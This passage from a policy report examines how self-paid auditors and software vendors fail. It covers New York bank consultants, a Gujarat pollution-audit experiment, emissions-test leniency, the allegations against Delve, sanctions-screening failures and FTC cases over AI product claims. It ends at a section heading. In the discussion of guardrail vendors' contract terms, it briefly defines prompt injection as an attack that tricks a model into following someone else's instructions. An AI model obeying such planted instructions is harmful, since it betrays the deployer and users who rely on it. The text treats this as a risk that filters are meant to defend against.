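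No study here tests the most serious part of the prediction, that excessive penalties lead to fewer launderers being caught. Testing it would require measuring how much laundering banks miss under light and heavy penalties, and the only estimate of misses in these studies comes from a model. The Dutch auditors ran into the same lack of evidence. The banks they examined had the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time staff working against money laundering in 2024, but the central bank doesn't assess whether its supervision is effective.

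## Whether auditors paid by the firms they check tell the truth

A supervisor that can't test every firm itself can require each firm to hire an outside auditor. California's SB 1119 makes each chatbot operator choose and pay its own auditor, and banks have hired outside reviewers on similar terms for years. The arrangement saves public money, but the auditor's next job may depend on pleasing the firm it is checking.

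### Three reviews for New York banks

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks licensed in the state, settled with three consulting firms between 2013 and 2015. In each case, a bank had hired the firm to examine the bank's compliance with money laundering or sanctions rules, and the state relied on the firm's report.

| | Deloitte | PwC | Promontory |
|---|---|---|---|
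| Bank | Standard Chartered | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | Standard Chartered |
| Period of the work | 2004–2005 | 2007–2008 | 2009–2011 |
| Settlement | June 2013 | August 2014 | August 2015 |
| Payment to the state | $10 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| Ban on certain new work | One year | Two years | Six months |

Deloitte's financial advisory arm reviewed Standard Chartered's anti-money-laundering practices. According to the law firm Orrick (2013), New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) found that Deloitte removed from its final written report a recommendation aimed at rooting out money laundering, and that it broke state banking law by giving the bank confidential information about other clients. DFS found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank break the law or had concealed any violation, as Deloitte stressed in a statement quoted in International Accounting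 Bulletin.

The PwC case looks worse. The bank hired PwC to find and add up its payments to countries under sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan. Posner (2014) explains that the results were meant to help determine the bank's fine, so the bank chose and paid the firm whose findings would affect its own penalty. According to Compliance Week, PwC's team learned in the 11th month of a 12-month job that bank employees had been falsifying payment messages. PwC's partners then gave in to pressure from the bank and cut references to the falsified information from the report. The omission was serious because screening software can't detect a name that has been deleted from a payment message.

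The bank paid $250 million in 2013, before the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) knew all the facts, and another $315 million in 2014 after a second investigation. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2018), filed in a later lawsuit between DFS and the bank, DFS says the bank told PwC to hide information. This is one side's account, but the bank's own announcement of the second payment, published under the name BTMU, also refers to "instructions given to" PwC. PwC's settlement states that its work "did not demonstrate the necessary objectivity, integrity, and autonomy", although DFS apparently found no violation of law. Gandel (2014), in *PwC fined for protecting bank that it monitored*, points out that PwC could still do plenty of other compliance work for banks.

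Promontory resisted more strongly. After a two-year investigation, DFS reported that Promontory had lacked independent judgement in its reports on Standard Chartered's transactions (Banking and Finance Law Daily, 2015). Promontory disputed this and accused DFS of "regulatory overreach", but settled two weeks later (Zagaris, 2016). In the settlement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, Promontory acknowledged that in certain instances its work "did not meet the Department's current requirements" for consultants. Because the work was at least four years old by then, the word "current" meant that Promontory didn't admit to breaking any rule that had applied when it did the work.

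Export Law Blog's *NYDFS Disciplines Consulting Group for Engaging in Legal Analysis*, which is critical of DFS, describes the changes as wording edits that the bank's outside lawyers wanted. Lawyers can have good reasons for such edits, for example if a draft misstates a sanctions rule. The settlement sensibly requires Promontory to document every change to a report for DFS that a client or its lawyers suggest, so that DFS can judge whether the change was a correction or a favour.

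DFS settled these cases four to eight years after the consultants finished the work. Both banks were already in serious trouble over sanctions, so the cases can't show how often banks get consultants to soften their reports. They do show that a report can mislead a supervisor without containing an invented fact. PwC's team found a problem, then removed references to it under pressure from the bank, and someone who read only the final report would have no way of noticing the omission.

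The penalties may also have been too low to change behaviour. Comsure reposted a news report in which an unnamed person put Deloitte's payment at about twice its fees for the job. If a fifth of such a fee is profit, the payment is ten times the profit, and giving in to a client makes financial sense when the chance of getting caught is below one in ten. The client's future business would raise that threshold, while damage to the firm's reputation would lower it. A consultant in 2005 could easily have thought the chance of getting caught was below one in ten.

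### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on whether different terms would make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

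Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, limited them to three years in a row at the same plant, and allowed the regulator to strike them off for false reports.

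The plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements, and this was apparently part of the reason competition had lowered prices.

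The researchers chose 233 plants at random and changed the terms of their audits in four ways. The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors.

- Assignment: the researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Payment: a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Repeat checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
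- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants in both groups. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates.

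| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new terms removed about four-fifths of the false passes, but auditors at the assigned plants still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. An auditor who makes up a number will naturally choose one that passes without looking too good. Under the old terms, the pattern was obvious. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat checks.

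Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. So the improvement didn't come only from better firms signing up for the new terms. The same firms could audit accurately but did so less often when the plant was the customer.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. (Measuring in standard deviations puts different pollutants on one scale.) Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but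 less than 10% of the time when readings were just over the limit. The size of the average effect is a bit uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

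Repeat checks can work even if they are fairly rare. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

The results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors. Roughly 30% of plants in each group also filed no audit in a given year, although the law required one. Some of the dirtiest plants were probably among them, and better terms for auditors do nothing about plants that don't submit an audit.

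### Vehicle tests in New York State

The Gujarat experiment didn't vary the number of competing auditors, so it doesn't show how competition affects them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied that effect using 28 million emissions tests done between 2007 and 2010 by more than 11,000 private garages and other licensed businesses in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't undercut each other. But they can offer customers a better chance of passing. They have an incentive to, because owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and an older car's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

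Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with roughly nine more passes per 10,000 tests. About 700 cars in 10,000 fail, so this is equivalent to passing one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The increase seems to be about three times as large for the first rival. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

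The effect varied with the type of car and garage:

| | Extra passes per 10,000 tests for each nearby rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | 25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established garages | 7 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | 29 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |
| Other cars | 11 |

Comparing older and newer cars is useful because cheating is easier with the older ones. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also clears several "readiness" indicators, which take a good deal of driving to set again. The rules allow two unset indicators for cars from 2000 or earlier and only one for newer cars, so a mechanic who has erased the codes is more likely to get an older car through.

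The other rows fit the same explanation. Of the new garages, 40% stopped testing within a year, so they badly needed customers and couldn't attract them with introductory prices. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages when others were nearby, so garages had less reason to do them favours.

But garages choose where to open, so the number of rivals nearby isn't random, and cars in places with many garages may differ in ways that the data on age, model and mileage don't capture. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't be interpreted as definitely causal.

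Their checks help, but each has a weakness. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, don't compete for customers, and their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each nearby garage, rather than rising. Competition doesn't explain this fall, so these fleets probably differ from the public's cars in other ways. The comparison between older and newer cars covers all model years, not only those just before and after the rule changed. Older cars also fail more often, so anything that raised pass rates in crowded areas might have affected them more.

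The study is therefore fairly good evidence that garages compete by being lenient, since another cause is unlikely to produce all these patterns at once. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. The fixed price may have made leniency more important, because garages had few other ways to compete. In Gujarat, where auditors could set their own prices, they seem to have competed on both price and leniency.

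### The accusations against Delve

SOC 2 is a voluntary audit in which an independent accountant reports on whether a software company's security controls exist and work. Large customers often want to see a report before they buy. Delve, a startup that raised $32 million in July 2025, sells software that it promises will get companies through the audit in days.

In March 2026 an anonymous Delve customer published a post attacking the company, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026). The post alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that the audit firms signed them without real checks. It also alleges that Delve's software gave customers ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

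The accusations rely heavily on a leaked spreadsheet with links to audit reports. By the accusers' count, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same awkward sentence about security software. The sentence comes from the section in which a company describes its own systems, and customers who use the same template could well end up with the same wording. The shared sentence also doesn't mean that the entire reports were identical.

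In all 259 reports that were supposed to test controls over a period of time, the auditor's conclusions stated that the response to security incidents couldn't be tested because there had been none, and the same word was missing from the sentence each time. All 259 also reported no significant changes in staff roles and no departing customers, which is hard to believe of so many companies. According to the post, some drafts even contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its business.

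Delve denied the accusations when they first reached its customers by email in late December 2025. Its chief executive called the claims "falsified" and assured customers that their audit reports were valid. He said that human error had made public a document that linked to drafts. Delve also published an article about its process, stating that no two audit reports are the same.

Delve's own email confirms that a document with links to draft reports was publicly accessible. Anyone with the files can check the accusers' counts. The counts don't show what the auditors did afterwards, because an auditor could take a pre-filled draft, carry out the tests and correct the text. Checking that would require the signed reports and the auditors' working papers. The post is an unhappy customer's accusation, not a finding by a court or regulator, and the customer admits to having passed on false security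 claims.

The author also describes buying the product, though this is only one anonymous customer's account. Delve first asked for $15,000. When it realised the customer might choose a competitor, it cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a simulated attack on the customer's systems. The customer signed because it wanted the job done quickly. Some of its own clients then accepted the report, apparently without looking at it. Others asked for the underlying tests, which the customer didn't have, and it lost several deals.

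### What the remedies cost

Assigning auditors removes the reward for leniency, but it also removes the reward for being good at the job, since a careful auditor gets no more work than a careless one. Pay for accuracy gives auditors something useful to compete on. (Reputation wasn't worthless in Gujarat even under the old terms. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that plants paid more for auditors known to be accurate.)

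In the experiment, the central fund paid about $420 more per audit than plants normally did. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The cost includes the repeat checks and the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution. They call these figures tentative, and the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does. The researchers raised the money for the fund themselves, so a permanent scheme would need a levy on the audited firms or public money.

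Assignment could be more expensive where an auditor needs months to understand a client's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed.

A milder reform is to pay the auditor upfront, as Bolton and colleagues recommend for credit rating agencies. New York's attorney general reached an agreement of this kind with the agencies in 2008. Upfront payment costs almost nothing, but an agency that wants repeat business still has a reason to rate generously. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly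 had more business at stake.

Repeat checks require a second tester who can measure the same thing. This is simple for wastewater and should be feasible for a chatbot, if the second tester can send the same messages to the same version of the product. It is harder for many claims in a security audit, such as whether a company trained its staff, because the only evidence to recheck may be the documents the company supplied the first time.

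A duty to record changes, like Promontory's, is much cheaper. It would probably have exposed the cuts PwC made under pressure from its client, if someone at DFS had read the record. It wouldn't help if a consultant expected the client to object and left the problem out of the first draft.

Tests can also leave less room for cheating. The stricter rule on readiness indicators seems to have stopped garages from giving newer cars easy passes in response to competition. But pass rates for those cars were about three percentage points lower than their age and other characteristics would predict, and some of the failures were probably false alarms, since a flat battery or an honest repair can also reset the indicators.

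A government could instead limit the number of competing testers. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market with high prices might sometimes be better than a corrupt one. They also suggest monitoring highly competitive markets more closely, though monitoring didn't eliminate the problem in New York State. Officials there made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of testing facilities in 2010. These checks and customers' complaints led the state to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109.

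An honest audit also has to reach someone who can act on it. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator received the auditors' readings and had a record of shutting off plants' power. Under SB 1119, the Attorney General normally gets only the operator's summary of the audit, so a chatbot operator would have less to fear from an honest auditor than those plants did.

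## Who was punished when a bought system failed

When authorities act on a failure, they usually act against the firm that used the system, because that firm has the legal duty. Cobham Holdings, Starling Bank and TD Bank all paid penalties after their screening or monitoring software let something through, and none of those penalties fell on a vendor. The penalties are weak evidence about whether the vendors were at fault, because the product may have been defective, or the firm may have set it up badly or spent too little on running it.

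### Cobham's "fuzzy" setting

The clearest case of a product fault is a small one. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, describes it in some detail in its *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018* (2018).

In June 2014 Metelics, an American electronics maker then owned by Cobham, agreed to ship $1.1 million of switches and related parts to Almaz Antey Telecommunications in Russia through a Canadian distributor. Metelics screened the order, correctly found nobody under sanctions, and shipped what it had in stock. On July 16 OFAC sanctioned the customer's parent, JSC Almaz-Antey. Because the parent owned 51% of the customer, the sanctions also covered the customer, although its name wasn't on the list. Metelics screened the order again before the second shipment on July 31, got no alert, and sent goods worth $745,322. Two shipments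 of samples, worth $10 each, followed that winter.

Cobham had set its third-party screening software to "fuzzy" to detect partial matches, but the software returned only list entries that contained every word of the search. When Cobham searched for "Almaz Antey Telecom", the software raised no alert, even though two unusual words matched, because the entry for the parent didn't include "Telecom". A search for just "Almaz Antey" would have found the parent.

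A setting called "fuzzy" that ignores partial matches looks like a fault in the product. OFAC doesn't say whether the vendor's manual explained this, so it's hard to tell whether the vendor misled Cobham or Cobham didn't read the instructions. Either way, Cobham could have found the problem by searching for a name from the list with a word added. The FCA later tested British firms in much the same way, using altered names.

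The maximum penalty was $1,990,644. OFAC judged the case non-egregious and accepted that Cobham had reported it voluntarily, so the base penalty was $125,010. The final settlement was $87,507, which is 30% below the base penalty and about 12% of the value of the illegal shipments.

Several things counted against the firm. Metelics had repeatedly missed warning signs, even though its customer had nearly the same name as a sanctioned company, and Metelics's own director of trade compliance had approved the shipments. The shipments had also benefited Russia's defence industry, and both companies were large and sophisticated and had been in trouble over sanctions or arms exports before. In the firm's favour, OFAC counted its cooperation, its later improvements, and the facts that Metelics had received no OFAC penalty in the previous five years and that the sanctions came halfway through the order.

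OFAC did not list the software's fault as a mitigating factor. The compliance director had relied on the software's result when giving approval, and OFAC treated that approval as a reason for a higher penalty. It advised other companies to make sure that their screening software is "sufficiently robust" and that staff know how it works.

Cobham replaced the software. It also bought a tool that identifies companies owned by sanctioned parties, because even perfect name matching would miss a subsidiary with a completely different name. The old vendor presumably lost a customer, but OFAC's notice didn't name it, so other companies using the same product couldn't learn from the notice to check their own settings.

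### Starling screened against 39 names out of 3,088

Starling, a British app-based bank, had a much larger gap. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from July 2017 its system compared individual customers only with sanctioned people who were British citizens or residents. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people and entities on the British list, or about 1.3%.

In January 2023, an internal review at Starling found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. Starling corrected the configuration within two weeks and screened its 3.5 million customers again, which produced about 48,000 alerts. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

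The FCA attributes the gap to a misconfiguration and doesn't blame the product. It doesn't say whether Starling bought the software or built it. Starling had also chosen to screen payments with a tool designed for screening customers. A later review of nearly four million payments generated 795,712 alerts and found potential breaches.

Calling the gap a misconfiguration makes it sound more accidental than it was. In March 2021 the FCA had told Starling that it was screening customers only against people with known links to Britain, contrary to its own policy, and that it had given little reason for accepting the risk. Nearly two years passed before the bank fixed it. Starling had no method for testing its settings and no regular figures on the number of alerts. Counting alerts once a week would have cost almost nothing. (Even without any sanctioned customers, a bank with millions of names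 to screen should get some false alarms.)

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, after a discount for settling. The fine covers both bad screening and the 54,359 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after agreeing with the FCA not to open any. The FCA estimated that Starling had earned £900,000 from these customers.

### TD Bank didn't want more alerts

The vendor was not to blame for the failure at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, though this is the case where blaming it would be easiest. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank installed transaction monitoring software in 2008 with some of the vendor's "off-the-shelf" rules and didn't consider whether they suited its own products and risks. The system lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic transfers over ACH, the network that carries wages and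 bill payments between American banks.

As a result, TD Bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), which reproduces a Justice Department announcement. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

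TD Bank had many chances to add to its ready-made rules, which can't cover every bank's business. In 2012 its staff proposed a rule for ACH transfers, and a senior manager rejected it. When the bank launched Zelle, a service for sending money to other people, staff asked for rules designed for it, but the bank relied on existing ones. One of these, written for wire transfers, checked for at least $10,000 arriving within five business days, although Zelle limited transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days.

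The managers had a financial reason to refuse. An analyst has to review every alert, and senior executives wanted the bank's costs to stay flat, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that didn't increase the number of false alarms, so staff could remove countries from monitoring but couldn't add any. Managers also described new rules as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

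A vendor would have trouble selling a better, more sensitive product to a buyer like this, even at the same price, because handling the extra alerts costs more than the software. TD Bank estimated that a planned replacement for its old system would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts.

Changing vendors also took a long time. TD Bank began considering it in late 2019, chose a new system in early 2021 and started using it only in August 2024. Meanwhile, it added no new rules to the old system for four years, on the grounds that the new one would cover them. Competition between vendors can't do much for a buyer that stops updating its current system because it plans to replace it.

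In October 2024 two TD Bank companies pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) lists penalties of $1.89 billion from the Justice Department, $1.3 billion from FinCEN, $450 million from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's penalty overlaps with the Justice Department's. The OCC, a banking supervisor, also restricted the bank's growth (OCC, 2024). TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

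| | Product | Configuration | Spending and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobham | "Fuzzy" search still required every word to match | Cobham picked the setting meant for partial matches but missed its limits | The compliance director approved shipments despite the similar names |
| Starling | No fault described | The system used 39 of 3,088 names, and a customer tool screened payments | The bank didn't test its settings or track alerts |
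| TD Bank | Ready-made rules were too general for the bank | The bank barely adapted them and left out most transfers | Managers kept costs flat and refused changes that meant more alerts |

Of the three vendors, only Cobham's could have prevented the failure by fixing its own software. Better instructions or safer default settings might have helped in the other two cases, but TD Bank didn't fix its problem even after its own staff identified it.

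### Vendors punished for their promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act directly against vendors. It mainly polices what they tell customers, so a vendor that promises little faces less risk of enforcement than one that promises a lot, even if the second vendor's product works better.

Evolv sells AI weapon scanners and had placed them in over 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody used to stab a student. The school then made the system more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. Laptops, binders and water bottles could set off the scanners. The school had to choose between fewer misses and fewer false alarms,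 but Evolv had advertised both.

The court order, included in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about its scanners without "competent and reliable evidence". Evolv didn't admit the allegations and didn't have to pay anything. It had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but not schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, had added scanners later, or had tried the system for at least 30 days before buying it.

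Presumably the reasoning was that those schools knew what they were getting, but a school in a 30-day trial sees the system's false alarms and not the knives it misses. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that schools and other venues stayed with Evolv and were highly satisfied. For the same reason, their satisfaction is weak evidence about how often the system misses weapons.

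Workado's product is technically closer to a guardrail because it classifies text. Workado advertised over 98% accuracy at telling AI-generated writing from human writing. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that its model had learned to classify only academic text, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In tests on non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The product may well have been accurate on academic text, so a customer who saw only results from academic text would have been badly misled.

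In August 2025, the FTC approved the final order, which includes no fine but requires Workado to have evidence for any claim about accuracy, keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC for four years.

accessiBe sold compliance itself. For $490 a year, its software promised to make a website meet WCAG, the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, within 48 hours of adding "one line of code". The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the software often failed on basic features such as menus, tables and images, and that accessiBe paid for reviews that looked independent. The company's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked, according to a passage of the complaint quoted in Silktide's *FTC proposes $1 million fine against accessiBe over misleading AI accessibility claims*. (Silktide works in the same field.)

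In April 2025 the FTC ordered accessiBe to pay $1 million and to stop claiming without evidence that its automated products could make any website compliant. The payment seems a weak deterrent, because it equals about 2,040 standard yearly subscriptions and accessiBe advertises that more than 100,000 websites use its products.

This kind of software also didn't reliably keep its buyers out of court. Monthly figures in UsableNet's *2025 Year End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* add up to 1,416 American lawsuits in 2025 against companies that already had an accessibility widget. UsableNet, another vendor in the field, concludes that widgets don't reduce legal risk. The count alone can't show that without the lawsuit rate among similar websites that don't have widgets. accessiBe replies that no customer has ever lost a court case because of its widget's failings, but that excludes any customers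 that paid to settle.

The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over an AI guardrail in 2025 or 2026. Its recent AI cases concern other kinds of promises. *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* (Gordon and Lawrence, 2026) describes one from May 2026, which involved Cox Media Group's claims about AI-powered advertising. Guardrail vendors may be too new to have drawn a case, or their business customers may complain less than consumers do.

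Politics may also make such a case less likely. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The FTC still approved the Workado order a month later, so it was still acting against unsupported claims about accuracy. But a year after that, it proposed treating some filtering as potentially deceptive. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that steering a model's output against consumers' reasonable expectations may deceive them, even if a company does it to comply with state law. Companies could avoid this through honest disclosure, and it isn't clear how far the policy would affect ordinary safety filters.

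### Contracts leave most losses with the buyer

A deployer that has to pay a penalty can try to recover the money from its vendor, but it may have signed away most of the claim. SafePrompt's *Terms of Service* offer its filter "as is" and limit the company's liability to the customer's payments over the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. The limit explicitly applies when the filter misses a prompt injection, an attack that tricks a model into following someone else's instructions.

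Under such a cap, a deployer that pays $50,000 a year for its filter could recover at most $50,000. That would cover the maximum penalty under California's SB 1119 for a negligent failure that affected ten children, but only 0.1% of the maximum if it affected 10,000.

Two other small vendors have similar terms. SovereignShield doesn't guarantee that its filter will catch every attack and accepts no liability for indirect losses from a security breach, even if the attack passed through its filter. Sphyr's *Terms of Service & Acceptable Use Policy* disclaims liability for harmful content because its product checks data about requests and looks for leaked passwords and keys, but doesn't interpret the text. A deployer that wants to stop harmful answers needs a different product, which is clearer from the terms than from a product name like "Agent Guard".

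Large customers can often negotiate better terms, and large vendors may offer them. There is also a reasonable case for capping vendors' liability, because a vendor that charges a few hundred dollars a month can't insure every customer against a multimillion-dollar lawsuit, especially when the customer chooses the model, the threshold and the users. Unlimited liability would probably drive small vendors out of the market or make their products much more expensive.

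But the caps weaken liability, which improved quality the most in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment. A vendor could instead guarantee something it controls. For example, it could promise that its filter will still catch an agreed share of test messages after every update, and refund the fees if the filter falls short.

Buyers can also sue vendors over their advertising. BloomsyBox, a small online flower seller, bought an accessibility widget from UserWay because it believed the product would make its site accessible and protect it from lawsuits. A blind person who couldn't use the site sued BloomsyBox anyway. BloomsyBox then brought a class action against UserWay under consumer fraud and other laws, as described in the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025). A class action makes sense here because few small customers have lost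 enough to justify suing alone.

Winning a case against a vendor is worth little if the vendor has no money. According to CFO Dive, the startup Air AI and its owners agreed to an $18 million judgment in a 2026 FTC settlement over false promises to entrepreneurs, but they will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. A deployer that relies on a young guardrail company runs the same risk.

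Insurance could cover some of what the vendor won't. It isn't clear yet whether AI insurers will ask for test results or only for proof that the deployer has a filter. A cheap filter would meet the second requirement.

### How the failures came to light

Cobham's illegal shipments surfaced because a company negotiating to buy Metelics noticed one of them. The knife Evolv missed became public knowledge because someone used it in a stabbing. Without the sale negotiations or the stabbing, agencies might never have recorded these failures. Starling's gap lasted five and a half years, and some of TD Bank's lasted more than a decade.

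The number of enforcement cases can't show how common failure is. Nobody knows how many other companies used the "fuzzy" setting that failed Cobham, or how many of them shipped goods to a sanctioned party's subsidiary as a result. The number of cases also depends on how actively agencies investigate.

Enforcement records probably understate product faults, too. OFAC had to establish that the shipments were illegal, which it could do without examining the vendor's code. An agency investigating a bank writes mostly about what the bank did, because the bank is the one it can fine.

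## What bank supervisors accept as proof that a vendor's system works

A supervisor usually learns how well a bank's software works from evidence that somebody else produced. Suppose a bank has bought name-matching software, and its supervisor wants to know whether the software catches misspelled names. There are four levels of proof:

- Vendor's statement: the vendor reports that its software catches 98% of misspelled names.
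- Buyer's own validation: the bank's staff run misspelled names through the software at the bank's settings and count the misses.
- Independent test: an outside firm with no stake in the result does the same with names it chose itself.
- Supervisor's test: the supervisor chooses the names and checks the results, as Britain's FCA does.

A tester who is more independent of the vendor has less reason to overrate the product, but may know less about the bank's customers and systems. For software that banks buy, American supervisors have relied mainly on the bank's own validation. In April 2026, federal supervisors made that validation easier for banks to skip.

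### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a statistical model is wrong or staff misuse it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

According to the FDIC (2024), a bank that bought a model was supposed to get evidence of how the vendor had developed it, test results, and a clear account of its limitations. The bank was also supposed to expect the vendor to keep monitoring the product and to tell customers what it found. Such information could have helped British firms that had to ask their vendors why a sanctioned name raised no alert.

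The bank then had to validate its own use of the product. Vendors often keep their code secret, so the agencies recommended two methods that don't need it. Sensitivity analysis means changing the input slightly and watching the output, for example removing the title from a sanctioned person's name to see whether the software still raises an alert. Benchmarking means comparing the results with those of another product. (Two products can share a blind spot, and the agencies warned banks not to take too much comfort from a close match.)

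Banks were also supposed to justify their settings and compare the model's output with what happened. When a model changed, the agencies recommended testing the old and new versions against the same outcomes. A deployer whose guardrail vendor updates the classifier automatically may have no old version left to test.

Validation was often harder than the guidance suggested. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* lists common obstacles, such as having no access to the developer, the code or the development data, and not knowing what the custom settings do. RiskSpan sells validations, but the complaint is plausible because vendors have good commercial reasons to keep these things private.

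The agencies' definition of a model covered any quantitative method that used statistical, mathematical or other theories to turn data into estimates, not only financial models. Some vendors argued that the guidance didn't cover them. Proofpoint's *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products* tells banks that the company, which sells cybersecurity products, doesn't build financial models.

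The guidance was never formally binding, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the agencies didn't say so in the text and tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations". A bank that ignored the guidance could therefore reasonably worry about its next examination.

### The missing outcomes in money laundering

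Ten years later the agencies explained how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering software. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) reminded banks that they remain responsible for compliance even if they use someone else's model. A bank should understand how the product works, tailor it to its own risks and have a plan in case the vendor stops supporting it. The agencies also called it prudent to test thresholds periodically and to have the monitoring system independently validated. They thought banks should pay attention to independence when they outsource several functions to the same company, which might otherwise check its own work.

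The agencies acknowledged that banks lack information about outcomes. A bank can eventually check a credit model against which borrowers repaid their loans, but after it files a suspicious activity report, it often never learns whether the customer was laundering money. Validation can therefore show that monitoring software raises the alerts it should, but it is much weaker evidence that the software catches launderers.

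The 2021 statement let each bank decide whether its system counted as a model, and a simple tool that flagged payments above a certain value probably didn't. The agencies said they were adding no new expectations. In *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, Larson (2021) advised skepticism about that claim, since the statement also described what prudent banks do.

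### A signature in New York

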